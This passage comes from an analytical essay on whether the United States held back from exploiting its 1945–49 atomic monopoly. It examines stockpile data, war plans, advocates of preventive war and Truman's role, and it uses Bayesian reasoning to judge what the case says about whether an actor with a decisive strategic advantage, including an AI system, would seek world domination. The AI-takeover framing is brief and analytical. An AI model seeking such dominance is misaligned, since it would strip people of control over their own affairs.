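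Molotov's complaint had some merit. While the authority was being set up, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and hand over their most important atomic plants, and the Americans would still have had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the American lead would have been larger than before. The Americans had a similar fear about Gromyko's version. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, they were demobilising quickly and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, so they refused to give up the bomb before controls were in place.

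Bischof reports that Craig and Radchenko doubt the offer was sincere. They think the United States never seriously expected Moscow to accept it, and they point to a spy scandal in Canada that had made it politically impossible for Truman to share atomic secrets. But Stalin may have been no more sincere. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. If Stalin would have turned down any plan that left him without a bomb, we can infer little from his refusal about whether the American offer was sincere.

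On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the United States kept its bombs.

The Baruch Plan came closer than anything else the United States did to Bostrom's negotiated route to a singleton, although its authority would have governed only atomic energy. It would also have stopped every rival from building a bomb, which advocates of preventive war wanted to achieve by force. But the plan's punishments were for countries that joined and then cheated. The United States attached no penalty to staying out and imposed none when the Soviets did so. Because the Soviets could safely refuse, the offer was not coercive, even if its terms favoured the United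 States.

### The bombers sent to Britain in 1948

In 1948, Britain, France and the United States introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union responded by blocking the land routes into Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air. The United States also sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. According to Butler's *History of Bombers in Europe*, an official American account, about sixty aircraft from two bomb groups landed on 17 and 18 July for a planned 30-day stay.

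These aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. *The American bomb in Britain* (2016) counts three bomber groups in the deployment and calls it "nuclear bluff". Atomic-capable bombers came only in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War had begun, along with 30 bombs that lacked their nuclear cores. Few B-29s had been modified to carry atomic bombs. Jacob Battle, in a report from West Point, writes that Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, had only 22 modified aircraft available in 1947, and that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs.

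The bombers were meant to reassure Western Europe, which faced more than a million Soviet troops in eastern Germany alone, and to show that the United States would fight. Washington publicised their arrival but issued no ultimatum with it. The Soviets lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, but the bombers probably deserve little of the credit. By then the airlift had kept Berlin going through the winter, and Western sanctions had cut East Germany's imports by almost half, according to Weapons and Warfare. Sebastian Cox, in *Air Power Review*, writes that the Soviets could not have stopped the airlift without an act of war. The B-29s may have made the Soviets more reluctant to commit one, but they already had good reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

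The bases were the more lasting gain. In the summer of 1946, the American and British air chiefs had informally agreed to prepare English airfields for an atomic strike on the Soviet Union, and the installations were ready within two years. The Berlin crisis gave the Americans an occasion to move in openly. According to Butler, their stay was extended from 30 days to 60, then to 90, and finally the two countries agreed that American forces could stay indefinitely.

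### Three ways to code the case

Whether the United States exploited its monopoly depends on what counts as exploitation. The narrowest definition covers only conquest and forced disarmament, the usual ways to make dominance last by force or threat. A wider one adds coercion for particular gains, such as a concession at a conference. The widest also includes using the advantage to build an international order that favours its holder.

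| Definition of exploitation | What the United States did | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest or forced disarmament | Never attacked the Soviet Union or demanded its disarmament on pain of attack; occupied Japan after a war that predated the bomb | No |
| Coercion for particular gains | Bombed Japan to force its surrender; put pressure on Moscow in 1945, with little result; sent bombers to Britain in 1948 as a bluff | Partly |
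| Building a favourable order | Proposed atomic controls on its own terms; gained bases in Britain; relied on bombers to protect Western Europe while allied armies were weak | Arguably yes |

The last answer is only "arguably" because the United States might have built much the same order without the bomb. It was rich, its allies wanted protection, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the bombers' arrival himself. But Butler writes that the American and British governments turned to strategic bombers because rebuilding the Western armies would have taken years. The monopoly let the United States offer protection it could not yet provide with troops.

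The narrowest definition is the right one for the AI arguments, because they are about whether a country or an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to dominate the world. By this standard the United States did not exploit its monopoly, and if it could have, the case counts as restraint. Byrnes's failure in London does not change this, because he was not attempting world domination.

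The same limit applies to the optimist's argument. People in a weaker country who ask whether the leader in AI will leave them alone are asking about coercion as well as conquest, and the American record on coercion is mixed. Musk's praise for the rebuilding of Japan and Europe does not answer their question, because it is about how the United States treated a defeated enemy and its own allies. Rebuilding them was also a way to build an order that favoured the United States.

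## Whether the United States held back or lacked the means

If a country's rivals survive, that alone does not show whether the country chose not to dominate them or was unable to. By the narrow definition, the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Whether this was restraint depends on whether its bombs could have beaten the Soviet Union, and on what the Soviet army could have done in the meantime.

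### How many bombs there were

Very few people knew the size of the arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Brien McMahon, the senator who had written the law putting the bomb under civilian control. He complained that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The official numbers are now public, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

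| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

The 1947 figure is for the end of June. If the other figures are too, the United States had 50 bombs or fewer for about three of the monopoly's four years, and 170 two months before the Soviet test. The average bomb yielded 20 to 25 kilotons, about the same as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The arsenal later peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* estimates that the country built a total of about 66,500 nuclear weapons. The 179 it had built by 1949 were less than 0.3% of that total.

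These small numbers count sets of parts, so even fewer bombs were ready to use. One estimate, based on the historian David Rosenberg's 1982 article about the early stockpile, is that the United States probably had parts for seven bombs in early 1947 and that none was fully assembled. A well-trained team needed two days to assemble a bomb, but the wartime teams had returned to civilian life, and the army did not form a new one until August 1947. Truman was shocked when officials told him how few bombs he had.

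### Getting a bomb to its target

Only specially modified B-29s could carry Fat Man, the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The United States had made 65 of these aircraft, but only 32 were still in service at the start of 1948, all at one base in New Mexico. Six crews were qualified to fly atomic missions, and the air force could have put together another fourteen in an emergency. Up to a fifth of the Soviet cities on the target list were too far away for a B-29 to reach and return, so those missions would have been one-way. The B-29 was also a propeller aircraft, and the Soviet Union was getting jet fighters.

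Practice attacks on American cities went badly. In May 1947, 30 of the 101 B-29s assigned to a mock raid on New York never took off. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, who had taken over Strategic Air Command three months earlier, sent his crews on a mock attack against an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and at the altitude they would use in war. The crews had maps from 1938, which were still better than their maps of the Soviet Union. In 303 simulated attacks, the average miss was 10,000 feet, far enough that a bomb of the time would have left the target intact.

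The bomber force grew quickly towards the end of the monopoly. Strategic Air Command had 521 aircraft that could deliver an atomic bomb by 31 December 1949, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### The war plans and the Harmon report

American staff officers wrote a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union, all of which assumed that the Soviets would attack first. The first plan, Pincher (1946), did not specifically call for atomic bombs, and it noted that the United States had no bases from which B-29s could reach the most important targets. By contrast, a July 1947 study proposed dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow, and predicted about a million casualties and a fair chance that the Soviet government would ask for peace. The study assumed that the United States would have between 100 and 200 bombs, when it actually had 13.

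By January 1949 the war plan was Trojan, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities in about a month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved it while admitting that nobody could yet carry it out. Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, said he didn't have the means.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) is the best evidence of what American officers thought the nuclear monopoly could do when it was near its strongest. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, who doubted that bombing could win a war with the Soviet Union even if the bombers got through, asked for the assessment in October 1948. The Joint Chiefs gave the job to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The group reported on 12 May 1949, less than four months before the first Soviet nuclear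 test.

The committee had orders to ignore the chance that Soviet defences would stop the bombers. It assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and, as the original typescript by Harmon and colleagues shows, that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Four months earlier, LeMay's crews had missed by more than three times that distance on average. The committee therefore based its figures on a much more successful attack than anyone had reason to expect.

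Under those assumptions, Trojan's first month would have killed up to 2.7 million people and injured another 4 million. It would have cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. The committee expected the Soviet Union to lose 60 to 75% of its oil refining and 35 to 50% of its raw steel, but almost none of its electricity. If only half the bombs had arrived, deaths and damage to cities would have been about half as great.

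The committee thought the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' hold on their people. It expected most Soviet citizens to see the attack as proof that their government had been right about foreigners, and to become more willing to fight. It also expected a psychological crisis, which the Allies could use only if their armies and propaganda moved quickly.

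Target intelligence was poor as well. The air force thought it knew enough to attack 30 of the 70 cities immediately, but it would have to photograph the other 40 from the air after war began. Trojan held some bombs in reserve for the Soviet atomic programme. Harmon and colleagues found that nobody knew enough about the programme's sites to assign any of those bombs, and they did not expect the attacks on the cities to destroy much of it by accident. This is a serious problem for the harsh version of Bostrom's scenario, in which the United States threatens to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme. In 1949 it could not have bombed the Soviet programme with any confidence of destroying it, though it could have threatened Soviet cities until Moscow gave the programme up.

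But the committee also called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and it thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". It assessed only the first month of attacks because the plans for later ones were too sketchy to evaluate. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the conclusions, but they described the ones about Soviet morale as informed opinions on a subject that did not allow firm estimates. The services were fighting over money and missions at the time, so the navy had an interest in showing that bombing would not win a war, and the air force in showing that it would. The committee had two members from each service, which gave it some protection against both biases.

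An appendix to the report lists what the National Security Council wanted from a war with the Soviet Union. The Council wanted no government left on Russian territory to have enough military power to wage an aggressive war, and no surviving communist government to control enough industry to fight its neighbours on equal terms. Imposing those terms would have come close to exploitation in the narrow sense. American officials had therefore thought about how to make a victory last, though only in a war that the other side had started. They did not expect the bomb to achieve this alone, and the committee treated the air offensive as one part of a much larger effort. By then the United States had sent most of its army home, cutting it from 8.3 million soldiers during the Second World War to fewer than a million by the middle of 1947.

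The moral explanation passes its hoop test only if American leaders believed they had a workable plan for domination. The war plans come close to showing that they did not believe this, since the people responsible for Trojan said they could not carry it out. But Trojan was a plan for answering a Soviet attack. A government that meant to strike first could have picked the day, assembled its bombs and moved its bombers to Britain in advance, and caught Soviet defences unprepared. The war plans don't show how such an attack would have gone, and it might have done better than Trojan.

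### Deterrence without a Soviet bomb

Before 1949, the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, so mutual destruction, the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war, was not yet possible. But the Soviet army could reach Western Europe. American intelligence estimated that it could mobilise 245 divisions and send 120 of them west. The United States had one division in Europe in 1947, scattered across its occupation zone. Even at the end of 1949, the new NATO alliance could field only ten divisions in West Germany, and planners thought it would take at least eighteen to stop a Soviet advance at the Rhine.

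American planners therefore expected to lose most of the continent. Harmon and colleagues used an estimate that Soviet troops would reach the Rhine 5 to 10 days after the start of a war, the Seine after 25 days, and the Pyrenees and the Atlantic after 50 to 60. The atomic offensive would have used up most of the stockpile and taken 30 days, so Soviet forces could have been in Paris before it ended. The committee judged that the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviets' ability to make this first advance.

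An American attack would have led to Soviet occupation of the countries the United States most wanted to protect. To free them, the United States would have had to invade Europe again, as it had in 1944, or drop atomic bombs on its own allies' cities. It might also have lost the use of the British airfields that most of its atomic bombers depended on.

These estimates may have been too gloomy. The intelligence officers who drew up the timetable did not know how large an atomic attack would be or when it would come, so they left out its effects. The committee itself expected the Soviet advance to slow later, because the bombing would have destroyed most of the refineries that made aviation fuel. The planners also based their estimates on what the Soviet army could do, and they did not think that Stalin, whose economy was in ruins, wanted a war. But his reluctance to start one is weak evidence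 of what he would have done after American bombers had destroyed his cities.

A country can be deterred from seeking dominance even if it is able to achieve it. If the Soviet army would have defeated an American bid for dominance, then the United States was unable to dominate, and *q* was low. But perhaps the United States would have won after several years of fighting and the ruin of Western Europe, and held back because it was unwilling to accept that destruction. Its restraint would then be real, but it would show only how a country behaves when domination requires a long and devastating war.

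### Whether the small stockpile was a choice

An optimist can reply that the shortage of bombs was itself a form of restraint, because a government seeking dominance would have built bombs as fast as it could in 1945, kept its crews together and bought the aircraft.

The United States could have spent more on its military. A commission's plan for a larger air force would have raised the total military budget from $10.9 billion to about $18 billion by 1952. Time, describing the plan, wrote that a force able to win a war outright would drain the peacetime economy too much. After the Korean War began, the defence budget rose far above the plan's figure, from $14.3 billion in fiscal 1950 to $53.2 billion in fiscal 1951.

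Industrial capacity and bomb design also limited the stockpile. Refining uranium and making plutonium were huge industrial undertakings, and the first bombs used the material inefficiently. The number built fell from seven in 1946 to four in 1947. In April 1947, acceptable castings became available for an improved version of Fat Man. Designers then found a way to mix scarce plutonium with the more plentiful enriched uranium. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs with almost twice the yield of the old ones, and a more practical bomb entered service in March 1949. More money in 1946 would probably have brought these improvements forward, but putting them into bombs would still have taken time.

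A rough upper limit comes from assuming that the United States had increased production two years earlier than it did. It would then have built 43 bombs in 1946, 123 in 1947, 264 in 1948 and 284 (the real figure for 1951) in 1949. Its total would have reached 432 bombs by 1948, compared with the real total of 56, and 716 by 1949, compared with 179. The assumption is generous because the real increase depended partly on designs that nobody tested until 1948.

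An arsenal of 432 bombs is more than three times what Trojan required, but it is hard to say whether it would have been enough. By the end of 1949, planners thought that Strategic Air Command could deliver the 292 bombs in the next war plan, Offtackle. They expected to lose 35% of the bombers at night or half of them by day, and to be unable to make follow-up raids. A determined government might have reached that position a year or two earlier, while the Soviet Union still had no bomb, but it would still have faced the Soviet army and lacked the maps. The reply is therefore partly right. The stockpile of 1947 was much smaller than it had to be, but it is not clear that even the largest possible stockpile would have been decisive.

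It is also doubtful that the small number of bombs reflects a decision against dominance. Truman was shocked to learn how few there were, so he had not chosen to stop at 13. The country had disarmed quickly under strong public pressure to bring the soldiers home. But a president who wanted to use the monopoly against Moscow would surely have asked how many bombs he had. Truman's lack of interest is modest evidence that he was little inclined to dominate.

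The value of *q* depends on whether "able" means able with the arsenal that existed or with the arsenal that the United States could have built. *q* is low for most of the period under the first meaning and higher under the second, which treats the failure to build as part of the restraint. Bostrom's phrase about being in a position to achieve a decisive lead fits the second meaning. Either meaning will do, but someone who switches between them can count the same missing bombs as proof of both weakness and good intentions.

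### What doubt about ability does to the inference

Since the probability of exploitation was *q* × *p*, the probability of what actually happened was:

probability of no exploitation = 1 − *qp*

For hypotheses A (*p* = 0.8) and B (*p* = 0.2), the likelihood ratio is still 4 if the United States was certainly able to exploit its monopoly. If there was only an even chance that it was able, the probability that it would not exploit the monopoly was 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 under A and 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 under B, so the ratio falls to 1.5.

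| Ability (*q*) | No exploitation, if *p* = 0.8 | No exploitation, if *p* = 0.2 | Likelihood ratio | Forecast for the next able actor, from 50% | Same forecast with Laplace's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 32% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 35% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 48% | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The ratio drops fastest when *q* is close to 1. A 10% doubt about American ability reduces it from 4 to 2.9. The episode at least doubles the odds in favour of B only if *q* is 0.71 or more. At *q* = 0.2 the evidence is 0.6 decibels, below Good's one-decibel threshold. The two forecasts agree closely, so this result doesn't depend on whether one uses two hypotheses or Laplace's prior.

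The damage expected from a war weakens the evidence further. If the Soviet threat to Western Europe would have lowered the probability of exploitation to 0.5 even under A, then with *q* at 0.5 and B unchanged, the ratio is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2.

We should also be less confident that the United States could have dominated, because it did not. Suppose someone in July 1945 thought the country was equally likely to be able or unable to dominate, and that it had a 50% chance of doing so if it was able. If it was unable, it was certain not to dominate. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it was able therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3 once we know that it did not dominate.

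This helps explain the table's forecast of 44%, which is a weighted average of two cases. The probability that the United States had the means is now one in three, and in that case its restraint lowers the forecast to 32%. In the other case, which has a probability of two in three, it lacked the means, so the episode provides no evidence about willingness and the forecast stays at 50%. New documents that settled whether it had the means would therefore move the forecast to 32% or 50%, even though the outcome had not changed.

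People with different views of human nature will draw different conclusions about ability from the same event. If both start with *q* at 50%, the outcome lowers it to 21% for the pessimist who was 90% sure of A, but only to 43% for the optimist who was 90% sure of B. The pessimist's estimate falls further because inability is the most natural explanation for why a country so likely to exploit an advantage did nothing. Both are reasoning correctly, but neither can then cite the conclusion as independent support for the view that produced it.

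For the same reason, *q* has to be estimated from evidence other than the outcome, such as the stockpile figures and the Harmon report. Lowering *q* because the United States did not dominate the world, and then putting the lower figure into 1 − *qp*, counts the outcome twice.

The formula also treats willingness as visible only when a country really is able, but leaders act on what they believe they can do. If American leaders had wrongly thought that they could dominate the Soviet Union and had not tried, that would have been restraint, even though the attempt would have failed. If they had been able without knowing it, we could infer nothing about their scruples from their inaction. American beliefs about what the bomb could achieve varied a great deal. The planners of July 1947 assumed an arsenal that did not exist and thought it might quickly bring peace, while the Harmon committee in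 1949 had many more real bombs to consider and did not expect a surrender.

Finally, *q* depends on the task. Christiano thought the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons. That is much easier than ruling the world, though the United States would have had to keep doing it year after year for the result to count as lasting dominance. Someone might reasonably put *q* at 0.7 for keeping one rival from developing nuclear weapons and at 0.2 for imposing world government by force. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2 for a claim about the first task and 1.14 for a claim about the second.

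## The part played by democracy and by one president

Suppose that the United States could have dominated the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, and that its leaders knew this and held back. Whether we should expect the same of other powers depends on what stopped the Americans. If any leader would have been appalled by the idea of a nuclear war, a dictator would probably have held back too. But if Congress, the voters or Harry Truman's conscience stopped them, the episode is little evidence of how a government without such restraints would act.

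### What the advocates wanted

American officials were discussing a first strike within months of Japan's surrender. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) reports that the intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs recommended an atomic attack if Soviet industrial and scientific progress pointed to an eventual ability to attack the United States or to defend against an American attack. Almost any Soviet recovery from the war would have met the second condition. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would let no foreign power have atomic weapons unless it was a firm and fully trusted ally, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them if it started to do so.

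Other officers tried to redefine striking first as defence. General Orvil Anderson was the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000), the report argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is not aggression. Anderson taught the same doctrine as head of the Air War College from 1947. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie was blunter and strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs.

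The proposal that got furthest came from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Its final report, in December 1947, called for a change in "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", and said that the United States must be ready to take the offensive before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the proposal. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and sent the report to the White House with a letter saying that the decision was political and belonged to the commander in chief. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, added a letter explaining that the bracketed passages would have Congress redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally comes after an attack, and Gentile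 thinks Forrestal chose the word as a hedge.

During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Forrestal and Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, recommended that Truman consider carrying out Broiler, a war plan that required about 100 atomic bombs. Silverstone counts this as advocacy of preventive war. That description may be too strong, since Broiler belonged to a series of plans for responding to Soviet aggression, and the United States had only half that many bombs.

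The civilian advocates of preventive war included Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned to ban the bomb. Russell thought that war between the great powers was inevitable and would be far less destructive if it came while only one side had atomic weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a report written for the Pentagon, attributes similar reasoning to Winston Churchill and compares it to the case for having stopped Hitler early. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the bomb project, was another early advocate. John von Neumann's best-known remark on the subject, that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow he would ask why not today, dates from about 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

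Truman's government never adopted any of this as policy, but it was slow to reject it. Silverstone finds that Truman never answered the advocates directly before the Soviet test, and calls his response "lackadaisical". The government rejected the idea publicly in 1950, after Anderson told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. Vandenberg removed him from his post, and Truman said that preventive wars were the weapons of dictators.

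*The Immorality of Preventive War*, an essay on the History News Network, says that Americans during the Cold War dismissed advocates of preventive war as "a crowd of loonies". The historian Marc Trachtenberg once thought such ideas were marginal, but his research convinced him that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than most scholars realised. Two reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, a discussion of his work by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), found him a little too enthusiastic on this point. But the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defence were hardly a fringe, and they at least passed the idea to the president without objecting to it.

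Trachtenberg's finding supports the optimist's case in one respect, because a government shows more restraint by rejecting an option that serious people are urging than by never considering it. But it also makes it harder to claim that Americans in general found preventive war unthinkable. If many of them could contemplate it, the outcome depended more on the few who had to decide.

### Civilian control and Congress

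The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the bomb materials, the factories and the finished weapons from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president chose. The armed forces could have bombs only if the president ordered the commission to hand them over. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, Forrestal asked Truman to give the military permanent custody of the bombs. Truman refused, telling Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

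Civilian control therefore kept officers like Anderson and Ofstie from starting an atomic war on their own, but it put no check on a president who wanted one. The act let the president release the bombs without anyone else's consent, which made the outcome depend more on Truman's own views.

In theory Congress was the check on the president, because the Constitution gives it the power to declare war. The diplomat George Kennan thought this made preventive war impossible for the United States, because such a war needs secret deliberation and a quick decision, and the American system involves too many people in too many branches of government. A Senate debate about a surprise attack on Moscow would have given the Soviet Union warning. The historian Alfred Vagts observed that in the past aristocrats had usually proposed preventive wars in secret councils and seldom argued for them in public.

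But the argument assumes that a president would have asked Congress first. In June 1950 Truman sent American forces to fight in Korea without a declaration of war. He was answering an invasion, which is much easier to justify than an unprovoked attack, but his decision shows that the constitutional limit was weaker in practice than on paper. The proposal that Forrestal described in 1947 is evidence that the limit still mattered, since its supporters would not have wanted a law redefining aggression if they had thought the president could attack without one. Congress never passed such a law. Congress probably had the most influence over what would have come after the first bombs, because a long war against the Soviet army would have needed money and conscripts that only it could provide.

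### What the public thought

Americans were tired of war in 1945 and wanted their soldiers home. The Soviet people had suffered far more, and Stalin did not want another war either, so weariness was not unique to democracies. But voters in a democracy have ways to press their government to act on it.

Gallup's polls from those years, which Silverstone collects, show a public that feared the Soviet Union and did not want to fight it. From the spring of 1946, a majority thought Russia was trying to become "the ruling power of the world" rather than just protecting itself against attack. In October 1947, 70% wanted the United States to keep making atomic bombs. Yet in a poll taken between 29 August and 3 September 1947, which offered no statement in favour of war, half of respondents agreed that it was important to be on friendly terms with Russia without making too many concessions. Another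 6% would have made many concessions, 18% would have made no special effort to be friendly, and 21% wanted as little as possible to do with Russia.

The two polls that did ask about starting a war came later:

| Date | Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–14 July 1950 | "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" | 15% | 79% | 6% |
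| 26–31 August 1954 | Whether to start a war with the Soviet Union before the American lead in atomic and hydrogen bombs was gone | 13% | 76% | 11% |

The majorities are large, and the 1954 question included the main argument for war. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb on both dates, so some of those who said no may simply have feared retaliation. Neither question asked for reasons or mentioned an ultimatum, which might have seemed a way to use the monopoly with little sacrifice.

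Polls also measure opinion before a president has tried to change it. NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack as "repugnant to many Americans", but predicted that the American people would probably rally behind the war effort. If so, public opinion constrained the president less than the polls suggest. The advisers worried more that many Americans would afterwards doubt that the war had been just.

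### Truman's own aversion

The historian Alex Wellerstein makes the fullest case that Truman himself was the main restraint on using the bomb. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), he argues that Truman had little to do with the decision to use it on Japan and misunderstood the one important decision he did make, which was to spare the old capital, Kyoto. Truman took this to mean that the first bomb would fall on a military target, and learned only after Hiroshima how many civilians it had killed. In Wellerstein's view, Truman's shock and sense of responsibility became the main reason no one has used an atomic bomb since 1945. The bookseller Allstora's page for the book sums up the argument by calling Truman possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the century.

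Some of the evidence that Truman had scruples about the bomb dates from the time. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In July 1948, when the military wanted custody of the bombs, Truman told David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. He said this in private, during a crisis with the Soviet Union, to an official who had no votes to offer him. The strength of this evidence is hard to quantify, but it is much better evidence of scruples than anything in Truman's memoirs.

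But Truman also told Lilienthal that they should not use the bomb unless they absolutely had to. That September, Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but would make it if necessary. Truman hated the bomb but was still ready to use it in a war that someone else started. His aversion makes an unprovoked attack on Soviet cities very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about whether he would have turned down a kind of dominance that killed few people.

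Truman's memoirs are a poor guide to what he thought at the time. In them he dismissed preventive war, saying that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns that Truman was interpreting the past in terms of deterrence theory, which took shape after 1950. Before then, American planners thought mainly about winning a war with the bomb, and only secondarily about preventing one.

If Wellerstein is right, the outcome depended a good deal on luck. Truman was president because Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than three months into his fourth term, and the Democrats had replaced Wallace with Truman on the ticket only the summer before. Not every president shared Truman's revulsion. Dwight Eisenhower, under the same Constitution, raised the question of preventive war several times in 1953 and 1954 before rejecting it on practical grounds. This suggests that the moral objection came more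 from Truman himself than from the office, though it doesn't show what Eisenhower would have done in 1947, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union could hit back.

### Whether democracies start preventive wars

A more general explanation is that Truman acted as democratic leaders usually do. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, noted that a great power in decline has a strong reason to attack a rising rival while it can still win. He found that authoritarian leaders had often done so, but no democracy ever had. Democracies had instead accommodated the rival, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on how the rival was governed. The American response to the Soviet Union, which included founding NATO in 1949, fits this pattern.

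Schweller gave two reasons, both based on public opinion. Citizens supply the money and lives for a war, and they are especially unwilling to do so when nobody has provoked it and the case for it rests on a guess about the future. They also think it wrong to slaughter people on the mere assumption that their own safety will require it. A leader who depends on their votes has to take both objections into account. The political scientist Jack Levy points out in *Preventive War* that an elected leader bears the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. A democracy might therefore hold back because its leader is short-sighted, even without moral objections to the war.

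Levy thinks the claim that democracies *never* fight preventive wars is too strong. He finds it plausible that they are more constrained than other states, but thinks this still needs testing. One difficulty is deciding which wars count. Israel, a democracy, attacked Egypt in 1956 after Egypt had bought many Czech weapons, and fear of Egypt's growing strength was a major motive. But Levy can think of no war in which the preventive motive was enough by itself, so a defender of Schweller can often point to another cause. As Silverstone reports it, Schweller's thesis also covers only preventive wars launched by great powers, which excludes Israel.

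The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is harder to set aside. The Bush administration called its policy pre-emption, but it argued that Iraq's weapons would become a danger if the United States waited, not that Iraq was about to attack. Silverstone, writing a few weeks before the invasion, noted that 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House of Representatives had voted to authorise force, and that most Americans supported a war. He found that moral objections to preventive war were the main reason opponents in Congress gave, but with few exceptions only liberals raised them, and many other liberals voted for the war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the danger seem real, and most supporters thought the risk of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was reason enough for war.

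The invasion of Iraq does not contradict Schweller's argument, which he had limited in a footnote to wars against strong opponents. He wrote that democratic opinion and institutions work against such wars but not against wars on weak opponents, and Iraq was far weaker than the United States.

This limit makes it hard to explain American restraint with Schweller's thesis. In his account, democracy holds a country back when its rival is strong enough to inflict heavy losses in a war. The Soviet Union of the 1940s was such a rival because of its army. But the stronger it was, the less able the United States was to dominate it, and the less the case counts as restraint. A country with a decisive advantage faces only weak opponents, and Schweller does not claim that democracy would hold such a country back. His argument works best for a war that the United States could have won, but with terrible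 losses, and a prudent dictator might also have hesitated to start such a war.

Silverstone doubts that the early Cold War is a fair test of Schweller's thesis. Before 1949 the United States had so few bombs and bombers that it never really had to choose between its morals and its interests. Any attack would also have meant killing huge numbers of civilians with atomic weapons, so the public's reluctance may have had more to do with the weapons than with preventive war itself. He reports that two of the three studies that look most closely at why the United States did not attack, including Trachtenberg's, credit both practical limits and moral opposition. Only George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) firmly credits democratic norms.

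Even if those norms were strong in 1947, they may not last. Levy thinks the American record shows that attitudes to preventive war change over time. In 2017, during the North Korean nuclear crisis, an essay on the history website Bunk observed that politicians who opposed an attack mostly objected to its likely consequences, and that hardly anyone in mainstream foreign policy called the idea itself abhorrent. The essay somewhat idealises the past, since it counts Eisenhower's administration among those that found preventive war un-American. But if a norm can fade within sixty years in one country, "democracies hold back" is too broad a lesson to draw from the 1940s.

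### Rival explanations and limits on the lesson

Democracy and the shortage of bombs could each explain why the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union, but they affect the inference differently. The shortage is a *rival explanation* to restraint, and if it is correct, the case is no evidence about whether an actor able to dominate would choose to. If democracy is the explanation, the restraint was real, but we can expect it only from actors with similar institutions. Social scientists call this kind of limit on where a finding applies a *scope condition*.

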